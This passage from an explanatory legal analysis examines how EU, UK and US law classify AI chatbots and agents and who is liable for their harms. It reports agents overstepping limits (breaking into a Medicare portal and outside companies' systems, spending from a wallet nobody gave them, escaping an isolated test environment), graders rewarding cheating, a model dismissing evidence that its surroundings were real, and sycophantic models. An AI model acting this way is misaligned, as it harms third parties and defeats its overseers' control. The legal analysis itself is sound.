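| Custom GPTs in the public catalogue | Arguably an online platform, because users supply them and anyone registered can find them | How many people use them, and so whether they could count as very large |
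| Saved prompts and uploaded files | Arguably hosted for the user | Whether people who type a prompt are asking OpenAI to store it |

The DSA requires a risk assessment to cover the designated service "and its related systems". Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function could be one of these systems. They also compare ChatGPT with Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network, not its messaging. Similarly, the Commission designated WhatsApp in January 2026 based on the users of its public Channels feature.

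OpenAI could cite both examples to argue that the designation should not cover ordinary chat. But private WhatsApp messages have little to do with what appears in a public channel, whereas ChatGPT uses the same model to hold the conversation, decide whether to search and write the answer. A tendency to flatter would affect all three. The case for examining the model is therefore strong, but the case for treating every conversation as part of a search engine is weaker, because the designation is based on the number of search users.

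There is also a practical reason for broad coverage. A user in Lyon who asks Tarn Chat about painkillers may get one answer from the web and the next from the model's training, without noticing the difference. If only answers from the web were covered, Tarn could shrink the part of its service under supervision by making the model search less often, which would probably make its answers less accurate.

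### Grok inside X

Grok is in the same tier because its developer, xAI, built it into the social network X, which belongs to the same group as xAI. X has been a very large platform since 2023, so the Commission did not have to decide what kind of service Grok was. The source who spoke to Agence Europe said the conclusion about ChatGPT would have been different if that chatbot had also been part of a social network.

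Around the start of 2026, X users replied to photographs of women and children by asking Grok to undress them, and Grok posted the resulting images publicly. On 26 January the Commission opened an investigation into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok, and into X's recommender systems. The investigation was still open when the Commission designated ChatGPT seven months later.

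A user supplied each photograph of someone clothed and asked for the change, but Grok added the part that made the image abusive. X would therefore have difficulty arguing that it only hosted the images. eBay could lose the hosting exemption merely by promoting a seller's offer, and making an image goes much further than that. Describing Grok's account as just another user wouldn't help X either, because the exemption excludes users who act under the host's authority or control.

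This makes X look more like the maker of the images than their host, though no EU court appears to have ruled on the question. A victim suing for damages would need it resolved, but the Commission does not, because a very large platform must assess the risks of its own systems whether or not it is also liable for what they produce. The new AI Act ban on systems that make such images also does not depend on whether X counts as a host.

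A conversation with Grok on X takes place inside a service that the Commission already supervises, but the same conversation in Grok's separate app does not. The risk to the person in the photograph may be smaller in the app because Grok doesn't post the image publicly there, but the model generates the image just as readily.

### The gap in Britain's Online Safety Act

Britain's Online Safety Act (2023) also assigns duties by type of service, covering search services, pornography providers and services on which users encounter one another's content. *Standalone AI chatbots test limits of European online child-protection regimes* (Figueiredo and Brandstätter, 2025) described standalone chatbots as being in a "regulatory grey zone" under both this Act and the DSA.

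A chatbot can still fall within the British Act in several ways. The Act's definition of a search engine is broader than the EU's, because a service only has to search more than one website or database. An assistant that consulted a dozen medical websites could be a search service in Britain but not in the EU. The Act also counts content as a user's own if they made it with an automated tool and then shared it. This let Ofcom, the British regulator, investigate X in January 2026 over Grok's images without first deciding who had made them.

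Ofcom said it could not investigate xAI over illegal images that people created in the standalone Grok app, because of how the Act applies to chatbots. A companion chatbot that talks to one person, never searches and produces no pornography could fall entirely outside the Act. In February 2026 the government promised to close this gap by applying the Act's duties on illegal content to all chatbots. It planned to do so through a crime and policing bill then before Parliament.

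Those duties would work better for Grok's images than for many alignment failures, which can be legal even when they do harm. For example, a chatbot can usually tell a patient that she is right to distrust her doctor without breaking the law. The EU's risk assessment could still cover such an answer, at least if the chatbot had searched the web first.

### When a company wants the label

YouTube called itself a platform when that word suggested freedom from liability. Under the DSA, the label also subjects large companies to audits and risk assessments, so they may prefer to avoid it. Stan argues that OpenAI might have welcomed the label because platforms have a safe harbour for users' content. This overstates the benefit, because the safe harbour might cover a custom GPT that a user had published, but not ChatGPT's own answers.

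The DSA's liability exemptions do not mention search engines, although during negotiations the governments in the Council wanted to protect them like caches, which temporarily store copies of other people's data. Even if a court extended some protection to links, an answer the model composed would be unlikely to qualify.

The same label can also bring a commercial advantage. Under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the EU's competition law for the largest technology companies, the Commission ordered Google in July 2026 to share search data with rivals. Chatbots with search functions can qualify for this data if they meet the DMA's definition of a search engine, according to Search Engine Journal. Google has challenged this order and another on opening its services to AI rivals such as OpenAI, arguing that they would weaken privacy safeguards (Tuoi Tre News' *Google challenges EU orders to open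 up to AI, search-engine rivals* (2026)). OpenAI therefore has a reason to call ChatGPT a search engine when it wants Google's data, but to define search narrowly when the Commission examines ChatGPT's conversations.

The DMA could eventually impose duties on OpenAI as well. It does not list generative AI among the services it regulates, but it does list search engines. The Commission presumes that a company is a "gatekeeper", a business that others depend on to reach customers, if it meets three tests:

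- It has had annual turnover of at least €7.5 billion in the EU for three years, or a market value of at least €75 billion, and offers the service in at least three member states.
- The service has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. For a search engine, the business users are companies whose websites it indexes.
- The service has reached those user numbers in each of the last three financial years.

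OpenAI easily meets the market value test. The third test is harder to meet. ChatGPT's search feature launched only in October 2024, so the presumption probably could not apply before 2028. The Commission could act sooner after a market investigation, but it would have to show that businesses already depend on ChatGPT to reach customers and that its position is likely to last. A service can also meet the thresholds and avoid designation, as Bing did in 2024, when the Commission accepted Microsoft's argument that it was not an important gateway.

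As a gatekeeper, OpenAI could not rank its own services above competitors' in ChatGPT's search results. It would also have to offer rival search engines its data on what people search for and which results they click, just as Google must now do for companies like OpenAI.

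## 2026: Agents that act outside their instructions

The Commission classified ChatGPT by how it answers questions, but developers now also sell AI agents, which take a series of actions toward a goal with little human supervision. An agent can send emails, spend money or log in to other computers. In 2026 several agents did things nobody had asked them to do.

Suppose the pharmacy chain asks an agent from the fictional Tarn to find the cheapest supplier of a drug, and the agent breaks into a wholesaler's private price list. Tarn can't easily call the agent a tool and blame the user, because the pharmacy asked only for a price comparison. Tarn can't call itself an intermediary either, because no third party carried out the break-in. It could still say that the agent acted on its own, much as Air Canada did about its chatbot. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging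 Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Expert Reaction* (2026), published by the Australian science news service Scimex, an expert warned that "The AI went rogue" must not become a way for organisations to shift responsibility.

### The Medicare portal and the Claude tests

On 19 June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It retrieved public and non-public files, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patients' records.

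Anthropic found four incidents from 2026 in which its Claude models entered other organisations' systems during security tests. In the tests, Claude was told to break into a fictional target inside a simulation. Anthropic's instructions said there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

| | Medicare portal | Claude tests |
|---|---|---|
| Who built the model | OpenAI | Anthropic |
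| Who configured the agent and its surroundings | OpenAI, which let it use the internet without the safeguards of its public models | Irregular, a testing company, built the environments. Anthropic wrote the instructions and left off its usual safeguards against hacking. |
| Who ran it | OpenAI's research team | Anthropic, with Irregular's help |
| How the company described the cause | Unauthorised access by a model during internal training and evaluation | At first mainly a misconfiguration, later misalignment as well |
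| Who bore the harm | Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | Several outside companies, including one whose user data Claude downloaded and a security firm whose database it entered |

OpenAI had no customer or supplier to blame for the Medicare breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) shows that the company had recorded the breach internally by 12 August but did not email Services Australia until 10 September. The email went to an address for public tip-offs and described a "security vulnerability". The portal did have a weakness, but OpenAI's agent had exploited it to take files, which outsiders who report a weakness have not usually done. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email.

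Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the situation "unacceptable" and sought advice on whether anyone had committed an offence. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the access and for how it had responded.

OpenAI had disclosed 19 cases of misbehaving agents by mid-October, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). One agent paid for something from a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it, after describing the money in its written reasoning as "effectively abandoned". Another bypassed a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. An AI model grading that agent's work marked some of its answers correct.

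The grading matters for responsibility because poor grading can teach a model bad habits, as probably happened with GPT-4o's flattery. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, has suggested that OpenAI's earlier training rewarded cheating that its automated graders missed. If he is right, OpenAI helped cause the behaviour as well as failing to contain it. The company says it has since blocked models from using the live internet during training and evaluation. American courts generally don't accept a later fix as proof of earlier carelessness, but a claimant can use one to rebut a company's denial that a precaution was feasible.

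### Anthropic's two explanations

Anthropic first blamed the test setup. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026), it judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software around a model that lets it act. On this account, Claude attacked real companies because it believed they were part of the exercise, and whoever had left the connection open was at fault.

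In September Anthropic withdrew much of that explanation in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. It now attributed the behaviour to biased reasoning, in which Claude dismissed evidence that its surroundings were real, and to recklessness in pursuing the task. Anthropic's researchers had rerun parts of the incidents with altered evidence. Given clearer evidence that the internet was real, Claude Mythos 5 mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the attack was allowed. It went ahead much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

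Clearer instructions might therefore have prevented the Opus incident, but probably not the Mythos one. Anthropic believes that properly isolating the test environments would have prevented all the incidents. Both causes were necessary, but Irregular shared responsibility only for the isolation, since it had no part in training Claude.

The September account deserves more trust than the July one because it is based on experiments and makes the company look worse. In July Anthropic also wrote that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", which is a promise about repairs, not an admission of liability. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, has agreed to investigate all four incidents.

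### The label of an internal test

Both companies presented these events as internal research or testing. The Hugging Face break-in was similar, since an "internal-only research prototype" led it, according to Fortune (2026). Under the EU AI Act this label could remove a great deal, because the duties for general-purpose models mostly depend on placing a model on the market. Article 2 of the Act also contains two exemptions:

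- **Scientific research:** The Act does not apply to systems and models that someone develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development.
- **Work before release:** The Act does not apply to research, testing or development on a system or model before it goes on the market or into service. This work must still comply with other EU law, and the exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions".

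The research exemption is a poor fit for a model that its developer plans to sell, though it might cover a prototype that is only used inside the company. The second exemption excludes real-world testing, which the Act defines as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data and check that the system complies. That limit may therefore not apply to every agent that reaches the internet. OpenAI's agent was doing research on the live internet, so it comes closer to the definition than the Claude models, which Anthropic had meant to keep inside a simulation. A developer that fails to contain its tests may have a better claim to the exemption than one that openly tests on the internet. Even where the limit applies, the Act's detailed conditions for real-world tests cover only high-risk systems.

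Harm to outsiders can therefore fall outside the Act, unless the Commission establishes that some of a model provider's duties begin before release. Other laws leave gaps too. Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer has a defence if it never put the product on the market or into service, and only individuals, not companies, can claim. Hacking laws usually require intent. Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) wrote to OpenAI that its agents' break-ins "could be considered a federal crime", but the main American statute punishes intentionally entering a computer without authorisation, and nobody at OpenAI appears to have wanted the agents to do that. Lack of intent will become a less convincing defence if a company keeps running agents the same way after learning what they do.

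An outsider can still sue for negligence, but only after discovering the break-in. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic reached in July had noticed anything. Representative Casar's office asked OpenAI two questions that no outsider can answer: how often its internally deployed models had exceeded their authorised limits in the past year, and how many of those events it had disclosed to anyone.

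Developers test models before release to find out what the models can do, and they switch off some safeguards to do so. If every test brought the full duties of a product launch, developers might test less. That is a good reason to require less paperwork and fewer approvals for tests, but a much weaker reason to excuse developers from liability for damage. A carmaker, for example, can test a prototype without the approval it would need to sell it, but it still has to pay if the prototype hits a pedestrian.

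### How the AI Act's roles fit agents

The Act's heavier duties may not apply to agents already on the market. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) finds that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. It describes an experiment in which Anthropic had Claude run a vending machine. An improved version in the *Wall Street Journal*'s offices lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Running a vending machine is not one of the Act's listed sensitive uses, so such an agent would probably not be high-risk, however unpredictable it was. The provider of the underlying model could still have duties, particularly if the model posed systemic risk.

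Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act assumes that a system has clear boundaries when it goes into use, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that each company has a distinct role. Agents fit these assumptions poorly. Suppose the pharmacy chain asks Tarn's office agent to save managers time on staffing, and the agent starts ranking job applicants. The pharmacy would become the provider if it had given the agent this high-risk purpose. But it never asked for the ranking, and Tarn had excluded recruitment, so it isn't clear that either company gave the agent that purpose. The fairest reading is probably that the pharmacy becomes the provider once it knows about the ranking and lets it continue. Until then, the provider's duties may fall on nobody.

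The paper also argues that agents widen the gaps between what model providers, system providers and deployers know, and that disclosure duties do not solve the problem of responsibility divided among many companies. The Claude tests partly illustrate this, because Irregular built the environments and none of the Act's roles obviously fits a company that builds tests for someone else's model.

That criticism does not fit the Medicare breach, because OpenAI held every role and had all the records, and still took almost two months to notice. The paper's objection to occasional oversight is more relevant, because a regulator that checks documents before release, and perhaps again a year later, would not have seen an agent enter a portal at about four in the morning.

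### Amazon v. Perplexity

In the incidents in Australia and in Anthropic's tests, agents entered systems that nobody had asked them to enter. Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, an AI search company, instead concerns an agent that did what its user wanted. Perplexity's Comet browser includes an assistant that can buy things on Amazon for a customer. Perplexity presents the assistant as a stand-in for the shopper, while Amazon treats it as a separate visitor that needs Amazon's permission. If Amazon is right, Perplexity may be breaking hacking laws each time someone uses the assistant on Amazon.

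In March 2026, a federal trial court sided with Amazon and temporarily barred Perplexity's AI shopping agent from Amazon's site (PYMNTS, *Appeals Court Overturns Ban on Perplexity AI Shopping Agents on Amazon*, 2026). The Ninth Circuit lifted the ban on 4 August because it thought Amazon was unlikely to prove that the agent had "accessed" its servers (Law360, *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot*). It reasoned that the user, not Perplexity, accesses the site through the agent (Rijo, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, 2026). The judges also wrote that a ban "would impair consumer choice" (quoted in MediaPost, *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban*, 2026).

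Amazon asked the full court to reconsider and called the tool "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). On 10 September the court left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The ruling concerned only the temporary ban, so the lawsuit can continue in the trial court.

An earlier case gives Amazon's position some support. In 2016 the Ninth Circuit held that Power Ventures, which gathered people's social media accounts in one place, broke the hacking law by accessing Facebook after Facebook had told it to stop, even though its users had consented. Amazon's case may differ because Comet runs on the shopper's own computer, though Perplexity's technology still determines what to click.

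The stand-in label makes sense when an agent buys the shampoo a shopper asked for, but much less sense if the agent also opens another customer's account along the way, because the shopper neither wanted that nor could have expected it. The label may also work against developers that run agents in their own research, because their employees are then the users. By the Ninth Circuit's logic, OpenAI's staff entered the Medicare portal, although a prosecutor would still have to prove that they meant to.

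### Who should be liable for an agent's unrequested acts

In September 2026, several US senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced models. They argued that this would give companies more reason to prevent attacks by rogue agents, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress with one Republican backer, is narrower. It would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months.

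| | The senators' call | The draft SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who would be liable | Makers and users | Developers |
| For what | Misuse of advanced models | A model's unintended actions against third parties |
| Kind of liability | Civil and criminal | Liability to third parties |
| Status in December 2026 | A call for legislation | A discussion draft |

The draft fits alignment failures better than "misuse", which suggests that a person directed the agent towards harm. Nobody did that in the Medicare case. Criminal penalties suit someone who knew of a danger and ignored it, not an ordinary customer whose agent did something unforeseeable. Hacking laws require intent, and the draft would address that gap by focusing on unintended actions.

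The main objection is that operators, the businesses and people who run agents, control the agents' permissions. An operator chooses which accounts an agent can open, how much it can spend and whether a person has to approve each step. If the pharmacy gives Tarn's agent its bank password and no spending limit, Tarn can't do much about it. Making developers always pay would insure careless operators and give them less reason to be careful. Anthropic's view that isolation would have prevented its incidents supports this objection, because isolating an agent means restricting its permissions.

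However, permissions work only if agents stay within them. Before they reached Hugging Face, OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated test environment by exploiting a previously unknown flaw. An ordinary customer could not have set a limit that would have held. Models with the same permissions also behave differently, and that difference comes from the developer rather than the operator. In Anthropic's simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, that model was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, while two newer models engaged in such behaviour about 30 per cent of the time.

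The objection is also weaker when the developer is the operator, as OpenAI was. But agents also behave this way outside developers' own tests. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 incidents from public documents, most of which METR believes happened in real use. Anthropic and OpenAI had published all 24, so the collection is little evidence of how often other companies' agents misbehave.

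A sensible rule would make the operator mainly responsible for damage an agent does with access it did not need, and the developer mainly responsible when an agent gets around a limit. The rule also has to cover acts that the agent's permissions don't address, as the Medicare breach shows. Operators rarely list every website an agent must not break into, and should not have to. A developer that sells an agent for use on the open internet should be responsible for training it not to break into other people's systems.

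Deciding which side caused an incident will often be difficult. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) divides the causes into those in the system (such as its training data), those in its surroundings (such as a malicious instruction on a web page) and errors in understanding (such as misreading a request). According to the paper, investigators need records that companies rarely publish, including the agent's written reasoning.

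Liability could also give developers a reason to search less for break-ins by their agents, just as it gave Prodigy a reason not to moderate, if finding one only exposes them to a lawsuit. Anthropic found its incidents by searching its own records, first about 141,000 test runs and then 481 million transcripts, and OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a similar review. A liability law would therefore work better if developers also had a duty to keep agents' records, search them and promptly warn anyone whose systems an agent has entered. Australia's government plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027 and could include such a duty.

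## December 2026: Laws that declare software a product

American judges have had to ask, feature by feature, whether an app is enough like physical goods such as chairs or water heaters to count as a product. A legislature can avoid the question by including software in the definition. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), lists software as a product alongside electricity and raw materials. It applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. The original text covered only products launched after that date, and the old directive of 1985 covered only those launched before it, so neither covered products launched on the day itself. The EU has since corrected this, according to *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a survey by the law firm Reed Smith.

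Chatbots already on sale stay under the 1985 rules at first. But a substantially modified product counts as a new one, and a software update can be a substantial modification. Roughly, the update must change the product's performance, purpose or type in a way its maker did not foresee in the first risk assessment, and create or increase a danger. If the fictional Tarn replaces the model behind Tarn Chat every few months, one of those replacements could well bring the chatbot under the new rules.

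A developer gains little by calling its technology a service. The directive does not cover services as such, but a digital service counts as a component if a product needs it to perform one of its functions and the product's manufacturer controls the connection. A voice assistant that operates household appliances is one example. *Neue europäische Produkthaftung*, a German book on the subject, describes the rule on software as service liability "through the back door" and the rule on connected services as service liability "through the front door".

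### Who is liable

The manufacturer is liable for the finished product, and anyone who develops software or sells it under their own name is a manufacturer. The maker of a defective component is liable as well. If either company is outside the EU, the injured person can also sue the importer or the company's authorised representative. The representative that a foreign model developer appoints under the AI Act could plausibly be liable for the model's defects too.

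Shops and online marketplaces are liable only as a last resort. A shop becomes liable if it fails to name one of these companies, or its own supplier, within a month of a request. The same rule applies to a marketplace if an average customer would think the product came from the marketplace or a trader it controls. Heather Oberdorf, who could not trace the Amazon seller of her dog collar, might have had a claim under that rule.

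Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside its manufacturer's control, and then supplies it, also counts as a manufacturer. A customer who downloads Tarn's model and fine-tunes it is acting outside Tarn's control, but if the customer fine-tunes it through Tarn's own interface, Tarn has arguably authorised the change and may remain liable. Unlike the Commission's one-third rule for model providers, the test for substantial modification does not depend on how much computing the customer used, so it could cover the kind of small change that made GPT-4o deceptive.

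### What the claimant has to prove

The claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court considers how the maker presented the product, who it is for and how people will predictably use it. Predictable use includes some misuse, such as misuse by children, so OpenAI's argument that Adam Raine broke its terms of use would probably carry less weight in an EU court.

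Once a claimant has made a plausible case, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence and to compile new documents from its records. DIHK, the German chambers of commerce, objected that companies could not be sure their know-how was safe without closed hearings. The directive partly addresses this concern by requiring disclosure to be proportionate and letting courts restrict who sees trade secrets.

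The court must presume that the product was defective in any of these situations:

- The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule that exists to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage during ordinary use, as when a glass bottle explodes.

The presumption about safety rules could expose a company to liability for classifying itself wrongly. Suppose a firm wrongly decides that its app is not a high-risk system under the AI Act and skips the required risk management. A person injured by the app could rely on that breach instead of proving a defect, if the requirement was meant to prevent that harm. This will matter more from December 2027, when the first high-risk duties begin.

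Once a defect is established, the court must also presume that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of such a defect. The presumption that will probably be most useful against AI developers applies when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure. The claimant then has to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The recitals give machine learning as an example of such complexity, and a claimant does not have to explain how an AI system works to show that proof is too difficult. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions.

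### Harms and defences

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property (unless it is used only for work) and the loss of private data. Property claims no longer have to exceed €500 (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*).

Purely financial loss, discrimination and invasions of privacy do not trigger liability under the directive. It would therefore not cover Derek Mobley's rejected job applications or an AI agent's bad trades. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves customers to bear its agent's losses, and the directive would not change that.

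A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the product went on sale. This defence does not apply to software the manufacturer still controls, so Tarn could not use it if an update made Tarn Chat flatter people.

The development-risk defence might help Tarn more. It protects a manufacturer if even the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time could not have revealed the defect, whatever the manufacturer knew. The defence would not cover flattery, which researchers have measured for years, but it might cover a wholly new kind of misbehaviour. It is hard to reconcile with the recital under which makers of products able to develop unexpected behaviour remain liable. But a recital cannot override an article, so the defence probably prevails.

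The outcome also depends on the country. In a survey updated in August 2026, the law firm Covington (2025) found that Germany and eight other states had chosen to keep the defence, while Finland's draft law left it out. A user harmed by an undiscoverable fault could therefore receive compensation in Finland but not in Germany.

If a company builds non-commercial open-source software into a paid product, the company is liable for the software's defects, while the software's authors remain exempt. Januschewsky, who runs a small business in Austria and builds software, doubts that the exemption would cover a free tool on a company's website.

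National law can no longer cap what a manufacturer owes the injured person, and neither can a contract. In *Product liability extended*, DIHK expects more lawsuits as a result. The injured person has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible. Claims generally expire ten years after the product's launch, or 25 if an injury is slow to appear.

### Which countries have passed the law

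A directive takes effect through national laws, which were due by 9 December 2026. Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia had finished theirs by late summer, according to Reed Smith. Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October, and the official gazette published it on 27 October. In Austria, consultation on a ministry's draft ended only on 12 November, and Januschewsky found no government bill in parliament by 4 December.

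In the summer, eleven other countries had draft laws, and some may have passed them since. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no publicly known progress.

If a country misses the deadline, an injured person there generally cannot rely on the directive against a private company. By the summer, France had only set up a working group and held consultations. The user in Lyon whom Tarn Chat misadvised about her blood thinner might therefore have to rely on older French law, under which it is less certain whether software counts as a product, or claim compensation from the French state for its delay.

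### A companion app built on Tarn's model

Suppose an eight-person firm in Leipzig sells a companion app that uses Tarn's model through Tarn's interface. Over several months the app agrees with a user's growing belief that her neighbours are spying on her, and she develops a psychotic illness. She could claim only if a doctor certified a recognised condition that affects her general health and could require treatment, since distress alone would not be enough.

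She can sue the Leipzig firm as the app's manufacturer, even if the fault began in the model. She can also sue Tarn if the model was defective and made the app defective. She would not have to show that Tarn helped build the app, as Megan Garcia tried to show about Google. Tarn's best defence would be that the app's design caused the problem, for instance through a system prompt telling the model never to contradict the user. That would be hard to prove if the model also flattered users of other customers' products.

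If her losses come to €60,000 and both companies are liable, she can collect the full amount from either, and the one that pays can seek a contribution from the other under national law. If the Leipzig firm pays and a court attributes three quarters of the responsibility to Tarn, the firm can recover €45,000. If the firm has gone bankrupt, Tarn has to pay the whole €60,000 and will probably never recover the firm's €15,000 share.

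A contract between the companies could change that division. The directive allows a manufacturer to agree not to seek its money back from a small software supplier. Tarn, the supplier here, is too large for this protection, but the directive does not expressly stop the Leipzig firm from giving up its claim against Tarn anyway. Covington reports that Germany left the small-supplier rule out of its draft because existing contract law made it unnecessary. The Leipzig firm might still challenge a one-sided waiver under German rules on unfair standard terms, which also protect businesses. If the challenge failed, it would bear the whole cost of a fault in a model it could not repair.

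### What the AI Liability Directive would have added

The withdrawn AI Liability Directive would have helped some people whose harm the product directive doesn't cover, such as job applicants excluded by a biased ranking. They would still have had to prove fault under national law. But courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, and could have presumed a breach of duty if a company refused. If a claimant proved a relevant breach that had probably influenced the AI's output, the court could have presumed that the breach caused the output. The proposal also covered businesses that use AI, whereas the product directive mainly covers those that make or supply it.

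*Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that members of the European Parliament argued in October 2026 about reviving the rules. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants a liability law that also covers testing and development. That would help outsiders whose systems an agent enters before its developer has released it, because the product directive gives the developer a defence in such cases. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative, replied that the AI Act is already a full rulebook. This is a weak answer on compensation, because the AI Act gives injured people no claim for damages.

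### The AI LEAD Act and a ruling from Hangzhou

In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the *AI LEAD Act*, a U.S. Senate bill that would classify every AI system as a "covered product". Its definition of a product's design includes "unexpected skills or behaviors", which would bring many alignment failures within product law.

| | EU Product Liability Directive | AI LEAD Act, as introduced |
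|---|---|---|
| Harm | Psychological harm needs medical recognition. Financial loss alone does not count. | Includes emotional distress, financial loss and damage to reputation. |
| Proof of bad design | The product lacked the safety people are entitled to expect. | Usually, a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. |
| A business that only uses or operates the system | Not liable as a manufacturer merely for using it. | Liable if it substantially modifies or intentionally misuses the system, or if the developer cannot pay or be sued. |
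| Contracts between developer and business customer | National law decides most questions about recovering money from each other. | A developer may not unreasonably limit its liability. |

The bill would also make developers strictly liable for unreasonably dangerous systems, even if they had been careful. But it ties the alternative-design requirement to claims of careless design, so it is unclear what a claimant would have to prove under strict liability. The bill would apply to lawsuits filed after it became law even if the harm came earlier, which Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* describes as potentially unfair. One of the bill's findings states that it does not implicate "expressive speech", but a court would have to decide that.

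In August 2026, PRIA's bill-tracking page *AI LEAD Act* still listed the bill as introduced, with no recorded votes. The bill does not appear to have advanced since. Two proposals from October 2026 are narrower. Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy's bill covers hacking by AI agents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

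China's Hangzhou Internet Court reportedly ruled in 2026 that a chatbot is a service and that its operator is liable only if it is at fault. The ruling would fit China's 2023 regulations, which already describe generative AI as a service. Still, one reported ruling is weak evidence of how Chinese courts will treat other chatbots, particularly any that cause physical injury.

### Whether the definition solves the problem

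Hawley compared AI to a defective toy car, for which parents can sue the manufacturer, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*. Legally defining software as a product makes such lawsuits simpler. A claimant in Germany can start with the defect, whereas Garcia first had to argue that the software was a product. A developer there can also buy insurance knowing which rules apply.

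The toy car is a poor comparison for harm that words cause. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered a newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader suffered a toxic reaction, but the Court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The new directive still excludes information, so Tarn would certainly cite this case.

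An injured user could reply that a chatbot's function is to compose answers, whereas a newspaper is the same object whatever its columnists write. This argument is more persuasive for a recurring behavior such as flattery than for a single wrong fact. Courts will no longer have to decide whether Tarn Chat is a product, but they will still have to decide whether a particular harm came from the software or from information.

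The cost to small developers is a more practical objection. Januschewsky, who was about to start testing a first app with outside users, argues that the directive matters more than the AI Act to small firms that build software. They now face uncapped liability, including for models they cannot inspect. Exempting them would be a bad solution, because their users would have no strict liability claim when the app was defective but the model was not. It would be fairer to stop large developers from making small customers waive their right to recover money for faults in the model. The AI LEAD Act's limits on developers' contracts come closer to this than the directive does.
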